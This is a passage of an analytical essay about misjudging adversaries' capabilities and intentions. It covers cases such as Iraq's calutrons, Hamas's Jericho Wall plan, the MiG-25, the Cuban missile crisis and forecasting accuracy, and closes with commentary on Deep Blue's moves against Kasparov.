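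The main hall at Tarmiya was about 80 by 120 metres and had room for 70 separators. If it had met its design specifications, it could have produced 15 to 30 kilograms of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs, and Iraq was building a duplicate at Ash Sharqat in the north. The whole nuclear programme employed an estimated 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. But when the bombing began, only eight separators were running and another 17 were being assembled. In one of them, the ion sources were approaching 100 milliamps and were available 15 to 25 percent of the time. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams, enriched to an average of only 4 percent. Davis and Kay do not know whether Iraq could have brought all 70 machines up to specification. The analysts had missed a serious attempt by competent engineers, but that was a smaller error than missing a working bomb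 factory.

The discovery began by accident early in the war, when an American plane diverted from another mission fired a few rockets at the largest building at Tarmiya. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it. Large air raids destroyed both sites. After the war a defector described a huge electromagnetic project, and in June 1991 inspectors photographed about 100 trucks leaving the back of a compound at Fallujah while Iraqi security men shot at them. Iraq then declared its enrichment programmes and handed over drawings. Even after inspectors began to understand what the calutrons were for, some experts found it hard to believe that Iraq had committed so much to them.

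### Hamas's "Jericho Wall" plan

In May 2022 Israeli military intelligence obtained a detailed plan by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, to invade southern Israel. The Israelis, who code-named the plan Jericho Wall, had found a more conceptual version in 2018, according to Ynetnews' *'Jericho Wall'*, an account of testimony to a military review panel. *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago* (Bergman and Goldman, 2023) describes a document of about 40 pages that set out a rocket barrage, drones to knock out the cameras and automated machine guns on the border, and large numbers of gunmen crossing by paraglider, by motorcycle and on foot.

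Israeli border sentries also watched Hamas fighters practise attacks on replicas of villages and of a tank. In July 2023 a veteran analyst in Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, warned that a day-long exercise resembled the plan. Elite Hamas battalions were drilling twice a week, apparently to seize Israeli villages, according to Hanauer and Connell's *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (2024), which draws heavily on press reports.

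Senior officers held two beliefs that made these reports seem unimportant. The first was that Hamas could not carry out the plan. Officials called it aspirational, and a senior officer in the analyst's unit called the scenario she described "completely imaginary". Israel's Southern Command had prepared for, at worst, several dozen attackers and six to eight crossing points, far fewer than the plan described. The second belief was that Hamas did not want a war. Israeli leaders thought it was deterred and would not give up the money coming into Gaza from workers in Israel and investors in the Gulf.

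The border would be quiet whether Hamas was unable to invade or unwilling to, so years of relative calm could not show which belief was right, or whether either was. Each belief helped officers explain away the evidence against the other. Because they thought Hamas could not invade, they could dismiss its drills as a show, and because they thought it did not want to, they could see its growing skill as no cause for alarm. Hanauer and Connell found no sign that any analyst had asked whether better assault tactics might indicate a change in the leaders' intentions.

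The army eventually tested its assumptions, but mainly the one about intent. In the weeks before the attack it set up "red teams", groups whose job is to argue against the accepted view, and asked them whether Hamas was deterred. At the end of September 2023 they largely agreed with the accepted view that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was acting pragmatically. Ability would have been easier to study, because an officer could have assessed changes in it without any theory of what Sinwar wanted. A later review led by the retired general Sami Turgeman found that in the year before the war Hamas had improved its means of hitting observation posts with rockets and explosive drones, and of breaching the barrier.

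On 7 October 2023 Hamas followed the plan closely, and its attack killed about 1,200 people. This showed that Hamas could carry out the plan against the defence it met, but only a few companies of troops held the border that morning. Officials told Bergman and Goldman privately that with reinforcements Israel could have blunted the attack or even prevented it. The judgement that Hamas could not overrun the border may have been right for a well-defended border but wrong for the actual one, which was thinly held partly because of that judgement.

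The error about intent took longer to trace. According to the German broadcaster DW, the Israeli military's 2025 inquiry concluded from captured documents and interrogations that Hamas had considered carrying out the plan as early as May 2021. Investigators also found that Hamas had come close at least twice in the following two years. Still, the Israeli view of Hamas's interests had some basis. Raad Saad, who had drawn up the plan for Hamas, opposed carrying it out because he expected Israel's response to devastate Gaza and bring Hamas down. Sinwar and the military chief Mohammed Deif removed him from his post.

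The inquiries also suggest that the failure was partly one of passing the plan on, not only of ignoring it. Bergman and Goldman wrote that the plan circulated widely among military and intelligence leaders, but the chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, says he learned of it only after the attack. Zitun's *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'* reported the same gap from the military's inquiry. Turgeman's panel listed a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall among the main causes, according to Lappin's November 2025 summary, *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*.

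The inquiry by Shin Bet, the domestic security service, covered the last hours, when agents had to judge whether an attack was imminent. Hamas activated 45 Israeli SIM cards between the evening of 5 October and two hours before the attack. Agents dismissed this because Hamas had activated a similar number at the same time a year earlier (Michigan Public, 2025). Their reasoning had some basis, since a sign that has appeared before without an attack is weak evidence of one. But *October 7* (Eyal and Ben Kimon, 2026) lists other, newly cleared indicators from the eve of the attack, including movements by rocket and anti-tank units and Deif's entry into an emergency shelter. Someone who dismisses each sign separately as routine can miss how unlikely it is that they would all occur in one night.

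Another retired general, Roni Numa, heads the panel on the handling of Jericho Wall. In his first public remarks, carried by Israel National News in July 2026, he said the army had failed for nearly a decade to understand plans placed at its doorstep, and had not realised that it did not understand Hamas. He also criticised units that had thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who knew Arabic and the culture. Testimony to his panel indicates that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry out the plan. This evidence comes from the military's own inquiry, whose mandate excludes the politicians.

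### The MiG-25

In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Western analysts knew the Soviet MiG-25 from photographs, speed records and radar tracks. These showed a very large wing, two enormous engines and a top speed approaching three times the speed of sound. By the usual account, the analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had built an advanced fighter that could both outrun and outturn American aircraft.

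The inference about turning was reasonable for an American fighter. How hard an aircraft can turn depends on how much lift its wing can produce compared with its weight:

n = ½ρv²SC / W

Here n is the lift as a multiple of the weight, ρ is the air density, v the speed, S the wing area, C the most lift the wing's shape can give and W the weight. Analysts could measure the wing from photographs and the speed by radar, but had to guess the weight. If they assumed the light materials an American designer would use, the large wing implied great agility. An analyst who guesses two thirds of the true weight overestimates n by half.

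The MiG-25 was heavy because its designers built it mostly of steel. They designed it to catch the B-70, a planned American bomber meant to fly at three times the speed of sound above 20 kilometres. An interceptor for that job has to climb quickly, fly fast in a fairly straight line, launch its missiles and return to base. At 2.8 times the speed of sound, air that piles up against the nose reaches about 280 degrees Celsius, even in the cold upper atmosphere, and ordinary aluminium alloys weaken well below that temperature. Steel keeps its strength and factories can weld it, but it is nearly three times as dense as aluminium. A steel aircraft therefore needs powerful engines and a large wing to hold it up, especially at 20 kilometres, where the air is about one fourteenth as dense as at sea level.

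In September 1976 the Soviet pilot Viktor Belenko flew his MiG-25 to Japan and asked for asylum in the United States. American experts examined the aircraft for three weeks and, according to *Bonanza or Bust?* (1976), an article in Time magazine, found outdated radar and targeting electronics, rust, and crudely riveted patches. The MiG-25's maximum range was 1,200 miles, compared with 2,100 for the American F-4 Phantom. The MiG had been designed to stop a bomber that never entered service.

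Parts of the aircraft impressed the experts, who considered its engines as advanced as anything made by General Electric or Rolls-Royce and admired the Soviet forging techniques. It was also an early version, far inferior to the reconnaissance model that the United States had tracked over the Middle East. Belenko had flown without the four missiles the aircraft normally carried, which the experts needed to judge how well it could fight. A new verdict based only on the rust and patches would have repeated the old mistake of asking what such features would mean on an American aircraft, this time leading to an underestimate.

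Some analysts in Washington then interpreted the disappointing result as a Soviet ploy, though a pilot who wanted to leave was a simpler explanation. They speculated that Moscow had sent the shabby aircraft to show that the US Air Force had been overreacting to an imagined threat. Others suspected that Moscow wanted the Japanese to anger it so that it would have an excuse to delay a settlement over the Kuril Islands. A State Department official told Time that this was far-fetched, but that it was how the Soviets thought.

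### Russia's army before February 2022

From late 2021, Western intelligence agencies saw signs that Russia might invade Ukraine and said so publicly, and they were right. Most well-known military experts expected a short war. They saw that the Russian army had gone through more than a decade of reform, had new missiles and aircraft, and had fought in Syria, while Ukraine had lost Crimea in 2014 almost without a fight.

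Cohen and O'Brien (2024), in *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, argue that the expert community grossly overestimated Russia's military capabilities and dismissed the chance that Ukraine would resist effectively. They call this an analytic failure well beyond normal error, and find the experts' certainty as remarkable as the mistake. A forecast of a war compares two sides, so errors about each can compound. If experts rate the attacker at twice its real strength and the defender at half, their estimate of the ratio between them is four times the true ratio.

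Russia's tanks, missiles and published doctrine were much easier to observe than its weaknesses. Outsiders could not easily tell whether units were fully manned, whether their lorries would keep running, or whether officers would report bad news to their superiors. In a Western army, modern weapons usually come with trained crews, maintenance and practice in working together, so an expert who had seen Russia's weapons could easily assume the rest. This does not fully explain the misjudgment, because the Russian leadership, which was judging its own army, also appears to have expected a quick victory.

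The war exposed the mistake when Russian columns stalled outside Kyiv and withdrew from northern Ukraine after about five weeks. This was partly due to a poor plan, so the army's performance in those weeks may understate what it could have done with a better one. Underestimating a defender can also make its defeat more likely. Cohen and O'Brien write that pessimism about Ukraine limited military support before the invasion, since aid seemed pointless if the war would end before it could matter.

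Several reviewers agreed with the study. The Cipher Brief's *What Analysts Missed Before Russia's Invasion and What They're Still Missing* criticises the media for still quoting many of the same analysts. The Bulwark's *How Did the Experts Get Ukraine So Wrong?* describes these analysts' long-entrenched and unwarranted pessimism about Ukraine. The National Interest's *Why Did the Experts Fail to Predict Russia's Invasion of Ukraine?* (2024) is more sceptical, and argues that it is inherently hard to predict how wars begin and what happens afterwards.

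That reply is partly right. Ukraine's survival did not prove that an expert who gave it a 30 percent chance of holding out was wrong, and a hundred experts who relied on the same information about one war should not be counted as a hundred separate failures. But if war is so hard to predict, forecasters should not be very confident. That difficulty excuses the cautious forecasters and makes the certainty that Cohen and O'Brien criticise look worse. Ukraine's survival favours a forecast of 30 percent over one of 5 percent by six to one.

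### Judging a choice as if one's own side had made it

In all four cases, the analysts made the mistake one would expect from someone who judged a method or feature by what it would mean if their own side had chosen it. Heuer's mirror-imaging usually explains misjudged intentions, but here it also distorts estimates of ability.

| What analysts considered | What it would mean for their own side | What it meant | Error |
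|---|---|---|---|
| Calutrons | A waste of money when better methods exist | A way to use cheap power and ordinary parts in secret | Underestimation |
| A plan for a mass invasion from Gaza | A fantasy, and ruinous to attempt | A rehearsed plan against a thinly held border | Underestimation |
| A large wing and great speed | An agile fighter | A heavy steel interceptor | Overestimation |
| A reformed army with modern weapons | A force with the training and supplies to match | Weapons without enough of either | Overestimation |

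Whether analysts overestimate or underestimate a capability depends on what they assume from their own side's experience. American engineers had good reasons to abandon the calutron, and analysts who assumed that those reasons applied in Iraq underestimated the method. American fighters with large wings also had light airframes, and analysts who assumed the same of the MiG-25 overestimated it. A general rule of assuming that adversaries are more capable would have improved the estimates of Iraq but worsened those of the MiG-25.

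The explanation fits the MiG-25 best and Hamas least well. Israeli officers judged Hamas's ability partly by ordinary extrapolation from its earlier, smaller raids. In *50 years and one day*, Milshtein (2026) compares the attack with the surprise Israel suffered in the 1973 war and blames groupthink, contempt for the enemy and trust in technology over cultural understanding. Contempt is a different mechanism because an officer who feels it thinks of the enemy as inferior, not similar.

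A simpler possible explanation is reputation. Analysts may have underestimated Iraq and Hamas because they thought them weak, and overestimated the Soviet Union and Russia because they thought them strong. These four cases cannot separate the two explanations, since in each the error matches the opponent's reputation. American agencies greatly overestimated Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002, when the country was weaker than in 1990, which is some evidence that reputation is not the whole explanation. But the earlier failure had given them a reason to be suspicious, so the two cases differ in more than Iraq's strength.

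The inspectors at Tarmiya correctly identified the site's purpose by looking for a process that would need everything they found there. The site had a 175-megawatt substation, and 132 transformers stood on either side of one large hall. Nearby buildings held equipment for process chemistry and massive air filters. The first team ruled out centrifuges and missiles, and the power supply and layout pointed to electromagnetic separation. This worked because the inspection teams included enrichment specialists who knew what a calutron plant requires.

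## Intelligence post-mortems on intent

In 1962 American analysts knew that the Soviet Union had nuclear missiles it could ship to Cuba. In 1998 they knew that India could explode a nuclear device, because it had done so in 1974. Both times they misjudged what the government would choose to do. In 2002 they made a different mistake about Iraq. They could not see any weapons, but inferred from the government's behavior that it had them.

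### Heuer's account and his remedies

In his chapter *Keeping an Open Mind*, Heuer argues that major intelligence failures usually come from faulty analysis rather than a lack of information. Analysts have the relevant reports but discount them because they don't fit what the analysts already believe about the country they are studying. When analysts know little about how its leaders think, they assume the leaders think as they do, which is called mirror-imaging.

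Heuer cites Abraham Ben-Zvi's study of five surprise attacks. Ben-Zvi distinguished strategic assumptions, such as the American belief in 1941 that Japan wanted to avoid war at all costs, from tactical indicators, or specific reports of preparations. Officials saw the threat and took precautions when the two agreed, but went with the assumption every time they conflicted.

Analysts can miss an adversary's intent by repeatedly waiting for one more sign. *In Further Remembrance of Jack Davis* (Bruce, 2016) reprints an essay in which Davis, a veteran CIA analyst, recalls how the agency missed the Arab attack on Israel in 1973. A supervisor told him that the analysts had decided not to panic until they saw a certain sign. When it appeared, they waited for another and then for a third, and by the time they saw the third, the war had begun.

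Heuer's remedies are meant to expose such assumptions. He advises analysts to identify the few assumptions on which a judgement depends and try to disprove them. He also advises them to keep a record of surprises, since surprises that are easy to dismiss one at a time may form a pattern. One CIA office had each report reviewed by three analysts who worked on other countries and were more likely to notice what the specialists took for granted. Another remedy is "thinking backwards", in which analysts suppose that an unexpected event has already happened and work out what must have led to it. Heuer also recommends playing the role of the other side, which psychologists have since tested, and appointing a devil's advocate. For example, the head of an American facility abroad could ask a colleague to plan a terrorist attack on it.

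These exercises produce more possibilities but do not show how likely each one is. Almost any event looks more plausible once someone has written a story that leads up to it. Heuer was also aware of the opposite danger, that people see patterns in random events. The CIA's *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), another chapter of his book, describes how Londoners in the Second World War found patterns in where German bombs fell, although the bombs fell almost at random. Some Londoners chose where to live based on these patterns.

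Knowing a country well does not guarantee a neutral view of it. During the 1969 border clashes between China and the Soviet Union, the CIA's Soviet specialists thought the Chinese were being provocative, while its China specialists blamed the Soviets. Each group had learned to see events from the point of view of the country it studied, and had also adopted the biases of that country's leaders.

### Cuba, 1962

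In the summer of 1962 Soviet arms deliveries to Cuba rose steeply. The United States Intelligence Board's *SNIE 85-3-62* (1962), a 19 September estimate for the president and senior officials, explained the build-up as an effort to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American attack. It said that the Soviet Union could gain a considerable military advantage from placing nuclear missiles in Cuba, but that this would be incompatible with Soviet practice to date. On 14 October an American U-2 spy plane photographed the missile sites.

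Sherman Kent, whose office had drafted the estimate, blamed the mistake partly on a lack of evidence. *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (Kent, 1964) notes that the CIA's inspector general reviewed more than a thousand reports from observers in Cuba and found eight that could be related to the missiles. Kent thought that two or three of them should have made the analysts stop and reconsider, but none had arrived by 19 September. Aerial photographs had also repeatedly shown that ground observers were wrong.

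Kent mainly defended the estimate by arguing that the Soviet leadership had made the mistake. The analysts had asked whether leaders who had been cautious in earlier crises, and who must know how Americans felt about Castro, would take such a risk. The American reaction was as strong as the analysts had expected, and on 28 October the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, backed down. Kent wrote that they had missed the decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake". He thought the outcome had in a way vindicated them.

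This is a weak defence, because the analysts' job was to predict what Khrushchev would do, whether or not it was wise. Their forecast depended on his seeing the risk as they did. Smith (2007), in *The Perils of Analysis*, finds no sign in Kent's article that anyone had tested this assumption. According to Smith, the analysts imagined a Russian-speaking Western rational actor who understood American public opinion. The real Khrushchev calculated that the United States would not dare to act once the missiles were operational. Kent's analysts believed that the Soviets wanted to deter an invasion, but he concedes that they did not consider that the Soviets might see missiles as an even better deterrent.

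It is also unclear how far the deployment was a mistake. To end the crisis, the United States promised not to invade Cuba and privately agreed to remove its own missiles from Turkey, and Castro stayed in power. If Khrushchev mainly wanted to protect Castro, the motive given in the estimate, he achieved much of his aim, though at the risk of nuclear war. Davis writes that CIA analysts eventually learned of another motive, which was that Khrushchev's generals wanted him to reduce the American lead in nuclear weapons and he thought refusing them threatened his power more than defying Washington did. An observer who credits him with that aim will judge his competence differently from one who thinks he simply misread the Americans, an ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem predicts.

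John McCone, the director of the CIA, had argued since August that the Soviets would install nuclear missiles in Cuba. He reasoned that the anti-aircraft missiles arriving there made most sense as protection for something more valuable. He was right, but the Soviet Union had sent the same weapons to other friendly governments without sending nuclear missiles. Smith cites one study that found no general lesson in McCone's success.

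An estimate that assumed the worst would also have been right. Kent objected that officials who receive such estimates either stop listening or become so frightened that they make bad decisions. He was just as sceptical of asking a team to play the enemy. One intelligence service had set up a mock Kremlin staff that included former Communists. Kent wrote that they soon produced impeccable Marxist solutions to Soviet problems, but that no actual Soviet leader would have considered them.

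### India, 1998

India surprised the American government by testing nuclear weapons on 11 and 13 May 1998, two months after the Hindu nationalist Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP) took office. David Jeremiah, a retired admiral who led the inquiry, told reporters that intelligence officers and policymakers had assumed the party would "behave as we behave". The BJP's election platform had promised nuclear weapons, but in Jeremiah's view the Americans expected the party to drop the promise once it faced the problems of governing, as Western politicians often do. They also could not see why India would sacrifice economic benefits by testing. But the party was serious about its promise, and it was in a hurry because its previous government had lasted only 13 days.

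Indian concealment is a rival explanation for the surprise. In 1995 and 1996 the United States showed India that it knew about preparations for a test, and Jeremiah thought this had probably prevented one. This disclosure also taught the Indians which signs American agencies looked for, and in 1998 they took care to avoid them. Only a few senior officials knew of the plan, and the government's public statements suggested that no test was coming soon. When a reporter asked Jeremiah how much of the surprise was an American failure and how much was an Indian success, he said the two were "about equal."

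Concealment explains why the agencies had no clear warning in the last days, but the BJP's platform was public. Concealment and the agencies' failure to expect a test also reinforced each other. The agencies had less reason to look for a test they did not expect, and only one analyst was regularly assigned to the problem. Jeremiah thought the agencies should have searched harder once the BJP came to power.

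Even so, analysts without the assumption might have judged a test more likely but still been unable to say when it would come. Jeremiah's team had ten analysts review the old evidence for five days, and with hindsight they could begin to piece together signs of a test. But similar activity had gone on for much of the 1990s without one. Several other countries Jeremiah consulted had also failed to predict the test. If specifically American values had caused the error, some of those countries might have done better, so the cause may have been a more widely shared belief that governments put their economies first.

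### Iraq, 2002

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, a large search team, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. The analysts had relied heavily on Iraq's conduct. Iraq had hidden its calutrons from inspectors, obstructed inspections for years and endured sanctions that cost it enormous sums in oil sales. It was hard to see why a government with nothing to hide would do this.

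Later inquiries found that Saddam Hussein, Iraq's president, wanted the sanctions lifted but also wanted Iran to think that he might still have the weapons. Davis writes that Saddam was more afraid of what Iran would do if it knew the truth than of the Americans believing he was armed. Iraq had also destroyed its weapons in secret and kept poor records, so it could not easily prove they were gone. Its officials had other things to protect, including the president's security and the country's prestige. In 1995, after a senior official defected, Iraq handed over a large collection of documents, partly to put the matter behind it. A CIA review in 2006 found that analysts had taken this as further proof of how much Iraq could hide.

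The less likely an unarmed Iraq was to obstruct inspectors, the more the obstruction should have counted as evidence of weapons. Suppose an analyst starts with 2:1 odds that Iraq has weapons and thinks there is a 90 percent chance that an armed Iraq would obstruct inspectors. If the analyst thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that an unarmed Iraq would do so, the obstruction multiplies the odds by nine, to 18:1, or about 95 percent. If the analyst knows of Saddam's other motives for obstruction and puts the chance for an unarmed Iraq at 60 percent, the odds rise only to 3:1, or 75 percent.

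The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010) that the analysts' inference was reasonable although its conclusion was false. Given Iraq's history, he thought, active weapons programmes were a more plausible explanation of its behaviour than the truth. Better analysis would have made the agencies less certain but would probably not have led them to the opposite conclusion. With the invented figures above, even the better-informed analyst thinks Iraq is probably armed. Still, the difference between 95 and 75 percent could matter a great deal to a government deciding whether to go to war.

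Jervis's argument is a better defence of the agencies' starting assumption than of how they used it. A weapons analyst told investigators that he and his colleagues had taken as given the senior analysts' judgement that Iraq had such weapons. They examined the evidence critically, but expected to be able to make the case for each suspected weapon. The judgement shaped their findings, which then seemed to confirm it. The agencies should also have become less confident before the war began, because inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, visited hundreds of sites and found no stockpiles.

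### Team B, 1976

In 1976 the CIA let panels of outside experts, known as Team B, challenge its annual estimate of Soviet nuclear forces. The panel on Soviet objectives, led by the historian Richard Pipes, accused US intelligence agencies of mirror-imaging. According to the CIA's *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, the panel argued that the agencies assumed Soviet leaders were as appalled by nuclear war as American leaders were, and therefore wanted above all to prevent it. The panel believed Soviet leaders wanted to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

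The panel had a point, because the agencies needed Soviet evidence to support their view of Soviet leaders. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) credits the panel with changing how the CIA assessed the Soviet threat, and argues that American analysts still make some of the mistakes it identified. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode* is less favorable. It accepts that an outside review was legitimate and that some of the criticisms were valid, especially on technical matters, but finds that the panel represented only one segment of opinion. By its own account, Team B was made up of people chosen because they took "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. Team B's report also described what the Soviets were striving for but did not try to assess their chances of success.

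The panel then overrated Soviet forces. It expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, roughly twice the actual number. It also considered whether the Soviet navy could find American submarines by methods other than sound. The Soviets had spent heavily on research into such methods, but nobody had seen a working system. The panel found this hard to understand and suggested that the Soviets might already have deployed one.

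Failing to find a system cannot support the suggestion that one exists. Leaving false sightings aside, observers will see nothing if there is no system, and they may see nothing even if there is one. Seeing nothing is therefore at least as likely without a system as with one. If the Soviets could hide a system perfectly, the panel would learn nothing from the failure to find it. If observers had a 40 percent chance of spotting a real system, seeing none should lower a 50 percent probability that it exists to about 38 percent. The research spending was a reason to suspect that a system existed, but the failure to find one was not a further reason. Some analysts made the same mistake about Iraq when they took the lack of visible weapons as a sign of how well Iraq had hidden them.

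Later evidence about Soviet intentions also partly favoured the agencies. Retired Soviet officers told American interviewers after the Cold War that the military had planned seriously for nuclear war, but that the political leaders feared it. During a 1972 exercise, Leonid Brezhnev reportedly trembled when he had to press a button that launched missiles with dummy warheads. The assumption that Soviet leaders felt about nuclear war much as American leaders did may have been mirror-imaging, but it seems to have been roughly right.

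### Failures that everyone remembers

Heuer's chapter on hindsight (CIA, 1999) describes experiments that measured how much knowing the outcome distorts judgement. In one, 100 people read a short account of an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and estimated the chances of four possible outcomes. Those who were not told the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who were told that the British had won gave it 57 percent, though they were asked to judge from the earlier information alone.

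Across six such experiments, with 547 participants, being told that an outcome had happened roughly doubled how likely it seemed. It also changed which facts people considered relevant. Warning participants about the bias did not remove it. Heuer suggests that investigators ask whether the opposite outcome would also have seemed predictable from the same information. For Cuba it surely would have, because Khrushchev's record of caution would have looked like an obvious clue if he had sent only defensive weapons.

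Investigators also have few successes to compare with the failures, although Kent writes that formal estimates had correctly predicted other governments' behaviour in hundreds of cases. Even surprises attract little attention if they turn out well. Davis mentions the collapse of East Germany's government, which the CIA's experts failed to foresee. Without the successes, investigators cannot show that mirror-imaging makes errors more common, because analysts may have reasoned the same way when they were right. The belief in Soviet caution that misled analysts in September 1962 may have produced many correct forecasts before then.

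Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, avoided this problem by scoring successes and failures alike. They collected the judgements of 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa from 2005 to 2011. In internal drafts, the analysts gave most of their forecasts a numerical probability, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then established what had happened. Mandel and Barnes removed the forecasts that were too vague to score, which left 1,514.

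The analysts were on the right side of 50 percent in 94 percent of cases. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.074. Someone who always answered 50 percent would have scored 0.25, and a perfect forecaster 0. The analysts were also too cautious, since events they called likely happened more often than they had forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. When Mandel and Barnes added back the forecasts with ambiguous outcomes, counting each as partly right or unknown, the score worsened only to 0.090. Separately, counting the forecasts without a number as 50 percent gave 0.097.

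A 94 percent success rate still leaves about 90 wrong forecasts. A historian who studied only those could fill a long book with real examples of the analysts' failings without showing how often they were right.

Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, doubt that the result applies to intelligence forecasting in general. Almost all of the forecasts covered less than a year, and many may have been easy. Experts rated their difficulty only afterwards, when hindsight could have affected the ratings. The Brier score also penalizes false alarms and misses equally, while governments care far more about missing a disaster. Tetlock and Mellers note that analysts whose only error was failing to predict a world war should not expect public praise.

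A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, partly answers the charge that the questions were easy. It collected 3,622 forecasts and scored 2,013 that used words such as "likely" instead of numbers. The analysts again did well but were too cautious, and the results did not support the idea that easy topics explained their success. But a high average score does not show how well analysts anticipate a government's break with its past behavior. If a war starts in a region in one half-year out of fifty, someone who always predicts peace is right 98 percent of the time and misses every war.

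## Expert commentary on engine moves in chess and Go

Chess and Go commentators judge moves during the game, so broadcasts and same-day reports preserve what they thought before they knew the result. In two matches, the computer they were judging played at least as well as the best humans. IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in New York in 1997. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players of the previous decade, by four games to one in Seoul in 2016.

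### Deep Blue's pointless rook move

Deep Blue chose its moves by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions they led to. Murray Campbell, one of its builders, says in Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* that it examined 100 to 200 million positions a second. It usually looked six to eight pairs of moves ahead, but in some situations 20 or more.

Late in the first game, Kasparov had two pawns side by side, each two steps from the far edge of the board, where a pawn can become a queen. Deep Blue's obvious try was to check his king with a rook, which would have forced him to respond. Instead, on move 44, it moved that rook to d1, where it neither gave check nor blocked the pawns. Kasparov pushed a pawn and Deep Blue's side resigned. The check would probably not have saved the game. *The Man vs. The Machine documentary* (Friedel, 2014) reprints notes from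 1997 in which the grandmaster John Nunn followed one line after the check to move 58, and Kasparov still got a new queen.

Campbell blames a bug. He told Foo (2014), in the radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that Deep Blue had been calculating the move that would hold out longest, then switched at the last second to a very bad one. He calls the move random. In the online discussion *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt asked who would program an engine to pick a random move, though a bug can have that effect without anyone intending it.

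The statistician Nate Silver made the move famous in his 2012 book *The Signal and the Noise* by claiming that Kasparov had taken it for a sign of superior intelligence. The radio series *The Engines of Our Ingenuity* tells a similar story, in which Kasparov spent the evening puzzling over the move with a chess computer and decided that the apparent blunder showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating. If he did think so, it was not a foolish idea, because a machine that sometimes looked 20 pairs of moves ahead might well have seen that the check was hopeless too.

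### A move that looked too good for a computer

Kasparov publicly complained about a strong move that Deep Blue played in the second game. By move 36 Deep Blue, playing White, could send its queen into Kasparov's position and win two pawns. Chess computers of the time were notorious for taking material, and Kasparov liked to set traps for them by leaving pawns to take. Here, while Deep Blue's queen was taking them, he could have advanced a pawn in the centre and opened lines for his own queen and bishop. Grandmasters in the audience predicted that Deep Blue would take the pawns, according to *Chess*, a column in The Independent from the week of the match.

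Deep Blue exchanged one pair of pawns instead, then placed a bishop directly in front of the centre pawn. The pawn could no longer advance, Kasparov's bishop stayed shut in behind it, and he could not make threats. The grandmaster Yasser Seirawan later called this "an incredibly refined move". Nautilus' *Why the Chess Computer Deep Blue Played Like a Human* (2014) quotes Kasparov, who wrote after the match that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger". He suspected that a human grandmaster had helped it.

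Kasparov could see that the move was good, but he underestimated the range of moves that a computer could find, so he credited this one to a hidden person. In *Deep Blue's cheating move*, the chess writer Albert Silver (2015) gave the position to the leading engines of the day, and they all chose Deep Blue's move. They also showed that the move was less exceptional than people had thought, because White could have started with the queen move after all, provided that the bishop then blocked the centre pawn before the queen took anything. These results remove the main reason for suspecting that Deep Blue had help in 1997, though they do not prove that it had none.

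Press accounts often merge the two episodes, but the move Seirawan praised was not the random one. It came from a different game, and he was right about it. Klint Finley, writing in Wired in 2012, quoted Seirawan's praise for the refined move and then reported that the move came from a bug. An article on TIME's website also attributed the move behind Kasparov's accusation to a glitch. If this version were true, a grandmaster would have admired a random move, which would be a striking case of overestimation.

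| | Game 1, move 44 | Game 2, moves 36 and 37 |
|---|---|---|
| What Deep Blue did | Moved a rook to a useless square | Passed up two pawns to shut down the centre |
| Quality of the move | Bad, in a game already lost | Strong |
| Cause | A bug, according to Campbell | Ordinary search, as far as anyone has shown |
| What Kasparov is said to have inferred | Extremely deep calculation | Help from a human |

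### Kasparov's resignation

Nine moves after the refined move, Deep Blue attacked Kasparov's queen with a rook. Exchanging queens would have left him in a hopeless position, and he resigned. The next day, in the street, his team told him that he could have drawn. In a passage posted in the forum thread *Kasparov-Deep Thought 1997 (second game)*, Kasparov describes standing still with his hands on his head. He had never before resigned a drawn position.

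The idea that would have saved the game was hard to see. Kasparov had to move his queen deep into White's half of the board, let White take a bishop for nothing, and then play a rook move that gave no check. After that, he could check White's king repeatedly without letting it escape, and claim a draw once a position had occurred three times. The Independent printed the analysis a few days after the game. One computer had found a good try for White, but further work produced an answer, a pawn move that made room for a check many moves later.

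Deep Blue had missed the idea as well. IBM published the machine's logs in 2000, and in *Komodo 8*, Albert Silver (2014) reproduces the entry for its last move. Deep Blue searched for about three minutes, evaluated its position as 1.6 pawns ahead, and predicted that Kasparov would exchange queens. Silver thinks the last move was the blunder and that the rook should have gone elsewhere. Nunn faults the move before it, saying White moved its king to the wrong square.

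Later analysis has also made the draw itself less certain than most accounts suggest. When Silver gave the position to Komodo, an engine far stronger than Deep Blue, White's advantage fell from about two pawns to 0.4, and he concluded that Kasparov could have saved the game. A reader replied that the same engine, given more time, finds a way for White to escape the checks and keep an extra pawn. An extra pawn is often not enough to win with queens and rooks still on the board, so Kasparov resigned too early in either case.

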